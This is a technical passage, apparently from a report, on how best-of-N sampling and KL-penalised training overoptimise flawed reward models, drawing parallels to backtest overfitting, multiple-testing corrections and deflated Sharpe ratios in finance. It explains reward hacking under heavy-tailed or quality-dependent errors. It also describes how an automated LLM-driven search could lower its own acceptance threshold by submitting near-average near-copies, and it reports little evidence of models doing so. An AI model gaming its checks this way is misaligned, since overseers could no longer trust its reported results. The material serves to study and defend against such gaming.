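With normal errors, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, so a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a correct response. A Laplace distribution has exponential tails, so each extra unit makes an error rarer by the same factor. The Student-t distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning its tails shrink more slowly than any exponential. An error of 100 is then almost as likely as one of 99, so a score of 100 gives almost no information about correctness.

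Gui and colleagues prove the general version for independent errors and bounded true rewards. As the number of samples N grows, the true reward from best-of-N approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, and levels off between the average and the maximum if they are Laplace. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the true reward eventually returns to the starting policy's average. In that last case, if any N gives a true reward above that average, the true reward must peak and then fall.

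In the example with three degrees of freedom, the best N is 11. It is 5 with one degree of freedom, which gives heavier tails, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes the best N, though it reduces the gain at the peak. If a small share of heavy-tailed errors is mixed into normal ones, the true reward still eventually returns to the average, and making the heavy-tailed errors rarer only delays this.

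Gui and colleagues checked the theory with simulated candidates. True rewards were spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, and the correlation between proxy and true reward ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. For each setting they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates.

- With normal errors, the true reward never fell, at any of the six correlations.
- With Laplace errors, they found no clear fall. The small dips that appeared were consistent with random variation around a plateau.
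- With Student-t errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward fell after a peak at every correlation.
- With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 samples. The theory predicts an eventual fall here too, but far beyond that number.

A better reward model delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 samples to 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30.

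### When bad responses have noisier scores

True reward can fall even with normal errors if the size of the errors depends on quality. Let σ(x) be the standard deviation of the error for responses with true reward x. The logarithm of the density of a high score s among these responses is approximately

−s²/(2σ(x)²) + sx/σ(x)²

As s grows, the s² term dominates, and it depends on x only through the size of the noise. The highest scores therefore come from the responses with the noisiest scores, whether those responses are good or bad. If the worst responses have the noisiest scores, best-of-N ends up selecting them.

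Gui and colleagues simulated this case with errors 7.4 times as large for the worst responses as for the best. At a correlation of 0.5, the true reward peaked at 4 samples, then fell by 1.94 from that peak by 512 samples. This fall was larger than the maximum possible gain over the average, 1.73, so the policy had become worse than random choice. At a correlation of 0.8, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the true reward fell after 32 samples. When the best responses had the noisiest scores, best-of-N kept improving up to 512 samples.

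True reward can fall even when the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true reward is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals the true reward except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where the proxy includes a normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high proxy scores come almost entirely from this middle group, so selecting for them brings the expected true reward back to zero.

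The effect is easiest to calculate for problems with right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct responses be normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong responses normal with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The means decide whether a second sample helps, and the standard deviations decide what happens in the long run:

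| | Correct responses have more variable scores | Wrong responses have more variable scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses have the higher mean | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Wrong responses have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls |

For large N, the highest of N normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one when

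μc + σc√(2 ln N) = μw + σw√(2 ln N)

Solving for N gives the crossover:

N = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

With a gap of 1 between the means, the crossover comes at about 23 samples if the standard deviations differ by 0.4, about 260 if they differ by 0.3, and about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2. A small error in estimating the standard deviations therefore changes the crossover point enormously.

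Yano and colleagues describe the crossover only as a rough scale for the best N, although the two agreed well in their simulations. The crossover can be far higher than the best N. If half the responses are correct and σc is 1, accuracy peaks at about 7 samples when σw is 1.4 and at about 14 when σw is 1.3, but the crossovers are 23 and 260. The approximation √(2 ln N) is too large for small N, and accuracy starts to fall well before wrong responses win half the contests.

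Real reward models often show the risky pattern. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem. Correct responses scored higher on average, but wrong ones often had more variable scores. The researchers also tested a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The rule splits the scores into a high group and a low group, treats these as correct and wrong, and stops sampling near the estimated crossover. It improved accuracy on problems where best-of-N eventually got worse, but not where more samples kept helping. Gui and colleagues tested a different collection of reward models and found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare and confined to writing code.

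### Why a KL penalty can fail

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to responses that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can't guarantee this when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because for any such distribution, some policy has an arbitrarily large average error and an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy.

The proof makes very large errors slightly less rare. Suppose the starting policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A new policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses raises the average error by more than 1, at a cost of about

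0.001 × ln(1,000,000,000/1,000) ≈ 0.014 nats

Producing an error above a million once in a million responses also raises the average error by more than 1, but adds only about 0.00003 nats of KL divergence. With an exponential tail, where errors above t have probability e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by 1 through errors above t requires about 1 nat however large t is.

If true reward has light tails, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, as the bound σ√(2D) shows. The policy then has a huge proxy reward, but its true reward stays near its starting level instead of improving or falling. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that weakening the penalty lets true reward rise without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit.

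Their theorem proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. They think the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing under a fixed penalty. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a set value, because a policy can then get more proxy reward by making rare errors more extreme while giving up quality elsewhere.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. The rewards from one model for 16,000 language model responses were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. They therefore suspect that errors related to quality, rather than heavy tails, explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured.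 But they allow that the reward models in that experiment may have had heavier tails than theirs, or that a stronger search would have found larger rewards.

Other limits on the policy can work where KL divergence fails. The online post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests capping how much more likely any action can become. If no response becomes more than c times as likely as before, the average size of the error can't grow by more than a factor of c. Best-of-N has such a cap because it makes no response more than N times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can penalise large increases in probability more strongly than KL divergence. The paper proves that a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the proxy reward from growing without limit for a class of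 distributions that includes some heavy tails, though not power laws such as 1/t³.

### Where the likeness to finance ends

A trading strategy's returns can also fall because markets change or other investors copy the trade. In the earlier decomposition, this loss and extremal Goodhart both belong to L − U, the part due to differences between the data and the conditions of use.

However, the developer can undo the damage by using fewer samples or returning to an earlier version of the policy, whereas an investor can't bring back the market that existed before others learned of the trade.

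Testing more unskilled strategies on old prices makes the best backtest look better, but the selected strategy's expected return stays at zero. By contrast, optimising harder against a reward model can lower the true reward.

The problem of unequal noise, by contrast, has a close parallel in backtests. Suppose an investor chooses between skilled strategies, which have a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and ten years of data, and unskilled ones, which have a true Sharpe ratio of 0 and one year of data. The standard deviation of the noise in the measured Sharpe ratios is 0.32 for the skilled group and 1 for the unskilled. With ten strategies of each kind, the highest measured Sharpe ratio averages 1.49 for the skilled group and 1.54 for the unskilled. With 100 of each, the averages are 1.79 and 2.51, so the wider search usually picks an unskilled strategy.

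The investor can correct this comparison because the length of each history is enough to estimate the noise in its Sharpe ratio. Multiplying each Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years gives every score a standard deviation of about 1. With 100 strategies of each kind, the best score then averages 5.67 among the skilled strategies and 2.51 among the unskilled ones. A standard reward model, however, gives each response a single score with no estimate of its noise.

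Heavy tails also need different treatment in the two fields. Kwa and colleagues note that catastrophic Goodhart can't occur if the reward is bounded, so a developer could cap the proxy reward. But financial returns are heavy-tailed, and in a trading system a bounded reward would penalise a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

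## Thresholds that rise with the number of trials

On five years of data, the best of 100 unskilled strategies has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.12 on average. Suppose an investor tries 100 strategies and the best has a ratio of 1.5. The investor can use a multiple-testing correction to decide whether 1.5 is far enough above what luck would produce. These corrections set a higher threshold as the number of trials grows.

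### From one test to many

A test of a single strategy uses its t-ratio, which is the annualised Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. Here, a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years gives 1.5 × √5 = 3.35, so the measured Sharpe ratio is 3.35 standard errors above zero. The p-value is the probability that an unskilled strategy would have a Sharpe ratio at least that far from zero in either direction. With daily returns it is about 0.0008, well below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

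That cutoff lets through one unskilled strategy in 20. Harvey and Liu explain in *Backtesting* (2015) that ten independent tests of unskilled strategies have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Statisticians call the probability of at least one false discovery the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction holds this rate to 5% by multiplying every p-value by the number of tests. After 100 trials, the p-value of 0.0008 becomes 0.08, so the strategy fails the 0.05 cutoff.

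Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by N, the next smallest by N − 1, and so on. No adjusted p-value may be lower than the one before it.

An investor who holds many strategies may tolerate a few bad ones and can use the Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli (BHY) method, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the strategies that pass. It multiplies the i-th smallest p-value by N × c/i, where c = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. If the result exceeds the adjusted value for the next larger p-value, the method lowers it to match. The factor c keeps the method valid however the tests are correlated.

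Harvey and Liu apply all three methods to six strategies, five of which would pass a single test:

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BHY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0496 |
| 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 0.060 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 |

One strategy passes under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under BHY. Harvey and Liu leave the largest p-value unadjusted, whereas the standard BHY method also multiplies it by c. The standard method would change the last two BHY values to 0.13 and 0.15, but the same four strategies would pass.

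Harvey and Liu recommend BHY for finance and would keep family-wise control for cases like a space mission, where a single failure would be catastrophic. But BHY is more lenient than family-wise control only when several strategies do well. If the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 is the only good result among 100, BHY multiplies its p-value by about 519, which gives 0.41.

### The haircut Sharpe ratio

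Many investors halve the Sharpe ratio of a backtest as a rule of thumb. Harvey and Liu instead adjust the p-value for the number of trials, then find the Sharpe ratio that would have produced the adjusted p-value in a single test. They call this the haircut Sharpe ratio. In one example, an adjusted p-value of 0.08 corresponds to a t-ratio of 1.75 and a Sharpe ratio of 1.75/√5 = 0.78, which is 48% lower than the original.

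The haircut isn't proportional. Harvey and Liu calculated it for three published strategies, each of which buys one group of shares and sells another:

| Shares bought | Sharpe ratio | t-ratio | Haircut, 10 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earnings relative to price | 0.43 | 2.99 | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| Recent winners | 0.67 | 4.70 | 11% | 19% | 23% |
| Low sensitivity to the market | 0.78 | 7.29 | 5% | 8% | 9% |

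This happens because the tail of the normal distribution thins faster further out. At a t-ratio of 7.29, a drop of 0.65 makes the p-value 50 times larger. At 2.99, the same increase in the p-value requires a drop of 1.5, half the t-ratio.

Harvey and Liu conclude that halving a backtest's Sharpe ratio is too lenient for ratios below 0.4 and too harsh for those above 1, where they put the haircut at 25% or less. That limit can't hold for every backtest, because the haircut depends on the t-ratio and therefore on the length of the history. With 100 trials, a Sharpe ratio of 1 over 20 years loses about 25% under the Bonferroni correction, but a ratio of 1.5 over five years loses 48%.

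A haircut Sharpe ratio is a p-value expressed in other units. It doesn't estimate what the strategy will earn.

### Correlated strategies

Bonferroni allows for the worst case, so it is needlessly strict when strategies resemble each other. If all 100 strategies were copies of one, the investor would have run only one test, but Bonferroni would still multiply the p-value by 100. Bootstrap tests avoid this by estimating the effect of correlation from the returns themselves. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, set out the procedure. The first such test for trading strategies, White's Reality Check from 2000, works as follows:

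1. Compute each strategy's average return above a benchmark, and note the highest.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing dates at random, with repeats, from the real one. Use the same dates for every strategy, so that strategies that rose and fell together still do.
3. Subtract each strategy's original average from its average in the artificial history, and note the highest difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the highest difference exceeds the highest original average.

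The subtraction in step 3 simulates the case where no strategy beats the benchmark, so the differences are due to luck alone. With 100 copies of one strategy, all the differences are equal, so the p-value is the same as for a single test.

The Reality Check treats even very poor strategies as if they matched the benchmark, so testing many of them can hide a good one. Hansen's Superior Predictive Ability test (2005) largely removes this effect by adjusting the subtraction for strategies that did clearly worse than the benchmark. Romano and Wolf (2005) repeat the test after setting aside the strategies that pass. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) note in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* that this identifies every strategy that significantly beats the benchmark, not just the best one, while still controlling the family-wise error rate.

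### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bootstrap tests need the returns of every strategy, including the failures. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a measure that needs only summary figures and also allows for returns that aren't normally distributed. The first step is the threshold, which uses the expected maximum m(N):

SR₀ = σ_SR × m(N)

The second step compares the strategy's Sharpe ratio with that threshold:

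DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) )

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, not annualised, T is the number of returns, and σ_SR is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials. γ₃ and γ₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of the winner's returns, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. The result is the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the highest Sharpe ratio expected from N unskilled trials.

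The square root in the denominator corrects the standard error of the Sharpe ratio for skewness and kurtosis. Skewness is negative for a strategy that makes small, steady gains and occasionally crashes. A history without a crash overstates such a strategy's Sharpe ratio, because the average return is too high and the standard deviation too low. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with more extreme returns, which make the standard deviation harder to estimate.

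Suppose the returns in the example are daily and normal, and σ_SR equals the theoretical noise of 1/√5, or 0.45 in annual terms. The threshold is then 0.45 × 2.51 = 1.12. The winner exceeds it by 0.38, or 0.38 × √5 = 0.85 standard errors. The denominator is almost exactly 1, so the deflated Sharpe ratio is Φ(0.85), or about 0.80, below the usual cutoff of 0.95. With monthly returns it would be 0.79, and a skewness of −2 with a kurtosis of 10 would lower it to 0.71.

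*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) also uses theoretical noise, because most of its recorded trials produced scores other than Sharpe ratios. With 545 trials and only 139 days of test data, the threshold for one strategy is a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualised. None of the paper's strategies came close to the threshold.

The best of 100 independent unskilled strategies reaches a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 only 3.9% of the time, so the winner's deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.80 doesn't mean there is a 20% chance that the result is luck. The 3.9% and 20% figures differ because the formula uses the standard error of one strategy chosen in advance, whereas the best of 100 results varies less than half as much. To reach the usual cutoff of 0.95, the winner would need a Sharpe ratio of 1.86, which the best of 100 unskilled strategies reaches in only about one search in 600. The cutoff is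 therefore much stricter than a 5% false-discovery rule, and also stricter than Bonferroni, which requires only 1.56.

Neither number is the probability that the strategy has skill, because that probability also depends on how common skilled strategies are. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list confusing such a number with that probability among five common mistakes. In their simulations, corrected measures such as the deflated Sharpe ratio did better than t-tests and the usual multiple-testing corrections.

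These methods address only the part of the gap due to chance in finite data. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, planted a strategy that used future prices, which no investor could know. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and easily passed the deflated Sharpe ratio test. Its high score came from the leak rather than from chance, so a longer history containing the same leak would only have strengthened the result.

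### How many trials were there?

Both kinds of test need a record of the search. *QuantCortex* (2026), a system for auditing backtests, has an incomplete record of its trials, so it reports performance figures and confidence intervals that apply only to the strategies in the study. Harvey and Liu cite a count of at least 316 published factors for explaining stock returns, and warn that thousands more may have been left unpublished.

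Leaving trials out of the count can reverse the conclusion. If the investor had really tried 1,000 strategies instead of 100, the Bonferroni p-value would be 0.8 instead of 0.08, and the deflated Sharpe ratio would be 0.54. A researcher who names one strategy before seeing any data has run only one trial, so the p-value stays at 0.0008.

Even with a complete record, it is unclear what counts as a trial. Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether analysts who study the same prices should correct for each other's tests, and whether anyone can test a strategy without already knowing some financial history.

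Correlation makes the nominal count too high. Analysts often replace it with an effective number of independent trials. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, estimate this number from eigenvalues, which show how many separate directions of variation there are among the settings tried. Another method is the Kish formula:

effective N = N / (1 + (N − 1) × average correlation)

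Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, measured the overlap in searches by language models that proposed about 100 trading strategies each. The Kish formula gave typical effective counts between 14 and 32, while the paper's overall estimate is 6 to 8 independent return streams. In the example, the deflated Sharpe ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.93 with an effective count of 20, which still fails, and to 0.98 with a count of 7, which passes.

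The Kish formula comes from the study of averages, and it can be badly wrong for a maximum. If every pair of 100 unskilled strategies has a correlation of 0.5, Pav's result gives an expected highest score of √0.5 × 2.51 = 1.77 standard errors, the same as for 16 independent strategies. The Kish formula gives an effective count of 2, for which the expected maximum is only 0.56 standard errors.

The deflated Sharpe ratio doesn't need an effective count in this case. The shared noise moves all the scores together without adding to their spread, so σ_SR already contains the factor √0.5, and reducing N as well would correct for the same overlap twice. An effective count is more useful when strategies form separate groups of near-copies. Ten groups of ten copies have roughly the same spread as 100 independent strategies, but only ten independent chances of a high score by luck.

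### The cost in missed discoveries

A stricter threshold also rejects more good strategies. In the example, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5 would reach the required 1.86 only about 21% of the time.

Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, measured this downside by planting genuine strategies among unskilled ones. Each simulation had 40 candidates, five of them genuine, and 322 days of data for choosing among them. A plain search adopted the candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio. A "gate" adopted the best candidate that passed four tests, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95, and otherwise adopted nothing. Zheng repeated each setting 400 times.

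| t-ratio expected of genuine strategies | Plain search: share of adoptions that were false | Gate: share of runs with an adoption | Gate: share of adoptions that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A gate that adopts less often will make fewer mistakes even if it chooses no better than chance. Zheng therefore added a control that adopted the plain search's choice at random, at the same rate as the gate. In the long run, the share of adoptions that are wrong must be the same for this control as for the plain search.

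The second row is the best evidence that the gate does more than adopt less often. In that row, the gate made about 19 adoptions, all genuine. If each had had a 24% chance of being false, as in the plain search, the probability of no false adoptions would have been about 0.5%. The first row is much weaker evidence because it includes only about seven adoptions. Zheng describes the gate as eliminating false discoveries among weak signals, but the 40% false discovery rate in that row contradicts this.

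The gate often rejected good strategies. A t-ratio of 1.44 over 322 days corresponds to a true annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.27, which most investors would be glad to have, yet the gate adopted nothing in 95% of those runs. At a t-ratio of 2.87, the plain search was already right 99% of the time, but the gate still adopted nothing in 40% of cases. Simulations based on the returns of 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds gave similar results.

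Zheng also found that the gate can fail without warning. When the tests used total returns instead of returns above the market average, market swings hid the differences between strategies, and the gate rejected every strategy, including genuine ones with a t-ratio of 4. An investor would probably have concluded that the candidates were poor.

### What counts as a trial for a reward model

In best-of-N sampling, each response is a trial. The developer knows N but not the size of the reward model's errors, and can't estimate it from the spread of scores, because the spread reflects both errors and real differences in quality. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of 100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, whatever caused the spread. A threshold of σ × m(N) calculated from the same scores would therefore be close to the highest score, however accurate the reward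 model was.

A sweep over checkpoints, the versions of a policy that developers save during training, is the closest match to a backtest. Each checkpoint counts as a trial, and so does each training run with different settings. The score is an average over test prompts, so its noise is easy to calculate. Suppose people compare 20 checkpoints with the starting policy on 400 prompts each, and no checkpoint is better than the start. Each measured win rate then has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest measured win rate should be about 54.7% by luck alone, and a Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to about 57% for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the effective number of trials is probably below 20.

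If the reward model does the scoring instead, the threshold accounts only for chance variation in which prompts were in the test. Adding more prompts would shrink that variation towards zero but would not change the reward model's own errors.

Reinforcement learning doesn't produce a set of separate trials to count. A run may score hundreds of thousands of responses, but the final policy isn't selected from among them, because every update contributed to it. Converting KL divergence into an equivalent number of samples doesn't help much, because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward. The bound σ_Z√(2D) on the growth of the average error is a better substitute for m(N), but it again requires knowing the size of the reward model's errors.

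### Why a common threshold cannot find a better response

No published study appears to have applied a Bonferroni correction, a haircut or a deflated Sharpe ratio to reward-model optimisation. In Gençay's searches, language models propose the strategies, but backtests rather than a learned reward model score them. The stopping rule that Yano and colleagues tested ends a best-of-N search based on the estimated score distributions of correct and wrong responses, not on a threshold that rises with N. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether such thresholds predict or reduce overoptimisation.

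The main limit of these thresholds is that subtracting the same value from every score doesn't change which candidate ranks first. As Gençay points out in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, a common threshold affects only whether the best candidate is accepted. It can reject the winner or stop a search partway through, but it can't pick out a better response that the reward model ranked second.

Rejection is also less useful for a language model than for an investor, because an investor can hold cash instead, while a chatbot has to answer. In the earlier best-of-100 example with equal variances, the winner's true reward was on average 1.77 higher than that of a random response. Replacing the winner with a random response would give up that whole gain. A threshold makes more sense when there is a good default, such as when a developer keeps the current policy unless a new checkpoint is clearly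 better.

Where true reward falls at the highest scores, a threshold favours worse responses. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, a response with a score of 2 had a 75% chance of being correct, and one with a score of 100 had a 51% chance. The second response clears any threshold more easily, much as the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 35 did.

Results from finance also suggest that these corrections do little to improve rankings. Santoni and colleagues simulated markets where they knew which strategies were genuine. The deflated Sharpe ratio ranked a genuine strategy above an unskilled one 98.8% of the time. A score based on the profit curve alone, with no correction for the number of trials, did so 98.6% of the time. Their own score, which combines the deflated Sharpe ratio with four other tests, reached 98.9%. On real market data, however, their score had no significant relationship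 with later performance.

The ranking of candidates can change when the correction differs between them. Two strategies with equal Sharpe ratios can have different deflated ratios if one has a longer history or fewer extreme losses. For reward models, the equivalent would be an estimate of the error in each response's score. Such an estimate could change which response ranks first, but the number of trials would not contribute to that change.

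## When the correction is part of the search

The thresholds described so far apply to a finished search. An automated search can instead recalculate its threshold from its own trials after each one, and use it to decide what to accept and when to stop. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay shows that a search can lower this threshold without finding anything better, and tests two ways to prevent it.

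### How an average trial lowers the threshold

In Gençay's system, a language model proposes a trading strategy, a backtest scores it, and a critic uses the result to guide the next proposal. After each trial, the system recomputes the deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold, σ_SR × m(N), from all the trials so far. A strategy becomes the current choice only if it beats the previous best and exceeds the updated threshold. When the search ends, the system checks the chosen strategy against the final threshold and reports "no certifiable discovery" if the strategy fails.

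Suppose the next trial scores exactly the average of the N trials before it. The sum of squared deviations stays the same, but the sample variance now divides it by N instead of N − 1. The standard deviation therefore falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N). The other factor, m(N), is roughly √(2 ln N), which grows by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N). Together, they change the threshold by a fraction of about

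−(1/(2N)) × (1 − 1/ln N)

This is negative for any N of 3 or more. At 100 trials, one more average result lowers the threshold by about 0.4%.

Gençay calls this effect variance dilution, and it accumulates. For 100 unskilled strategies with five years of data, the threshold was 1.12. If the search adds another 100 trials with average scores, σ_SR falls from 0.45 to 0.32, m(N) rises from 2.51 to 2.75, and the threshold drops to 0.87. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would now pass, although its backtest hasn't changed.

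The extra trials needn't score exactly the average to lower the threshold. Adding a trial that lies z standard deviations from the mean changes σ_SR by a fraction of about (z² − 1)/(2N), so at N = 100 any trial within about 0.9 standard deviations of the mean lowers the threshold. This does no harm when trials are independent draws, because the occasional extreme result raises the threshold enough to offset the many ordinary ones. Dilution becomes a problem when the searcher can choose to submit mediocre strategies, for example by making small changes to one it has already tried.

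One defence is to set a minimum variance. Gençay used 0.12, which is low among the variances recorded in eight earlier searches. This keeps σ_SR from going below 0.35. In the example, the threshold then stops falling at 0.95, so the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 still passes.

The other defence is to never let the threshold fall. It would then stay at 1.12 or higher, and the strategy would fail. But a single extreme result, even a terrible one, can raise the threshold for the rest of the search. Once a search has found a good candidate, submitting filler that won't raise the threshold may therefore work better than exploring further.

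Replacing N with an effective number of independent trials would make the problem worse, because near-copies would then reduce the count as well as the spread. Gençay therefore uses the full count in the live threshold and calculates the effective number only afterwards.

Gençay tested the defences by inserting 30 near-average, near-duplicate strategies at trial 30 in the records of twelve real searches. The unprotected threshold fell by a median of 0.18, and by 0.05 with the floor. The threshold that is never allowed to fall did not fall in any search. After the insertion, a new strategy passed the unprotected threshold in four of the twelve searches, compared with one search under each defence.

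### What happened in 53 searches

Gençay fixed the main protocol before running any of the 53 searches, each limited to 100 candidates. The language models were GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. In 41 searches, the models chose strategies for 453 US shares using data from 2017 to 2021, and Gençay tested them on data from 2022 to 2025. Six searches used 39 exchange-traded funds instead. Another six, which Gençay added later as an exploratory test, used data from company filings.

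The 16 searches without a threshold all reported a strategy. Of the 37 with a threshold, 36 reported no certifiable discovery. Gençay also measured how the strategies selected by these 36 searches would have performed, so the two groups can be compared:

| Setting | Median out-of-sample Sharpe ratio, no threshold | Median with threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US shares, GPT-4.1 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| US shares, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
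| Exchange-traded funds, GPT-4.1 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Company filings, GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The threshold changed the searches' reported results but didn't help them find better strategies. In both groups, the 95% confidence interval for every selected strategy's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio included zero.

These intervals typically extended 0.9 either side of the estimate. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.9 would have had only about an even chance of producing an interval above zero, so the rejected strategies were not necessarily worthless. Gençay included no genuine strategy among the candidates, so the study can't measure how many good ones the threshold would miss. Zheng's simulations, which did include genuine strategies, suggest that the threshold could miss many.

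The one certified strategy came from the search with the strongest in-sample record. A threshold on in-sample scores would pass the strongest record almost by construction, so this result is weak evidence for Gençay's interpretation that the threshold discriminates between strategies. The certified strategy's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio was 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

The 37 results are not independent either. Each combination of model and settings had only three to five searches, many searches shared the same prices and starting strategies, and Claude repeatedly selected the same strategy. The trials within each search also overlapped, so 100 of them amounted to only 6 to 8 independent return streams. Gençay estimates that counting every trial, rather than the effective number of independent trials, raised the threshold by 0.19 to 0.36.

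One stopping rule ended a search once the threshold had been at least as high as the best score for three trials in a row. All three searches that used it stopped after 8 or 9 trials and cost about $0.10 each, compared with $1.80 for a full search. The study had no planted strategy, so it can't show whether stopping this early would miss a good candidate that a longer search would find. Another rule gave searches extra trials each time they passed the threshold, and all three searches that used it ran to the full budget.

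There is little evidence that the language models exploited dilution on their own. The median share of candidates that were near-copies of earlier ones was 69% when the critic was shown the unprotected threshold, 65% when it was shown only ordinary results, and 64% when it was shown the threshold that may never fall. Gençay had predicted this pattern, but each median comes from only three searches, and the difference between 69% and 65% disappeared under a slightly looser definition of a near-copy.

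Like the deflated Sharpe ratio, the live threshold addresses only chance in the historical data. Gençay built this system on an earlier one, which guards against leaks separately by restricting the agents to tools that can't use future prices.

### Trials designed from earlier scores

Even an accurate count of trials isn't enough if the searcher uses earlier scores to design later trials. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show this with an attack on machine learning competitions, where entrants predict hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits many random sets of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score better than 50%, and combines them by majority vote.

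Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 labels, as in Blum and Hardt's experiment, and the attacker submits 1,000 guesses. The best guess should score about 52.6% by luck. The majority vote should score about 61%, because every guess it includes is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on each label, and these small advantages add up. On new labels, the vote would be right half the time.

A Bonferroni correction for all 1,001 submissions would raise the score needed for significance only to about 53%. The correction assumes that no submission depends on the hidden labels, but the majority vote depends on them through the first 1,000 scores. With k submissions and n labels, the majority vote's score overstates its true accuracy by an amount that grows roughly with √(k/n), while the overstatement for the best of k random guesses grows with √((ln k)/n).

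Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, got a similar result by simulating an ordinary analysis procedure. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

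### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls what the analyst can learn from the held-out data:

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The algorithm calculates this average on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two differ by less than a set tolerance plus some random noise, it returns the training average.
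4. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst who hasn't overfitted therefore learns only that the two averages are close. The noise also provides differential privacy, which means changing any one held-out example hardly affects the probability of any answer, so the analyst can't learn enough about individual examples to tailor a classifier to them.

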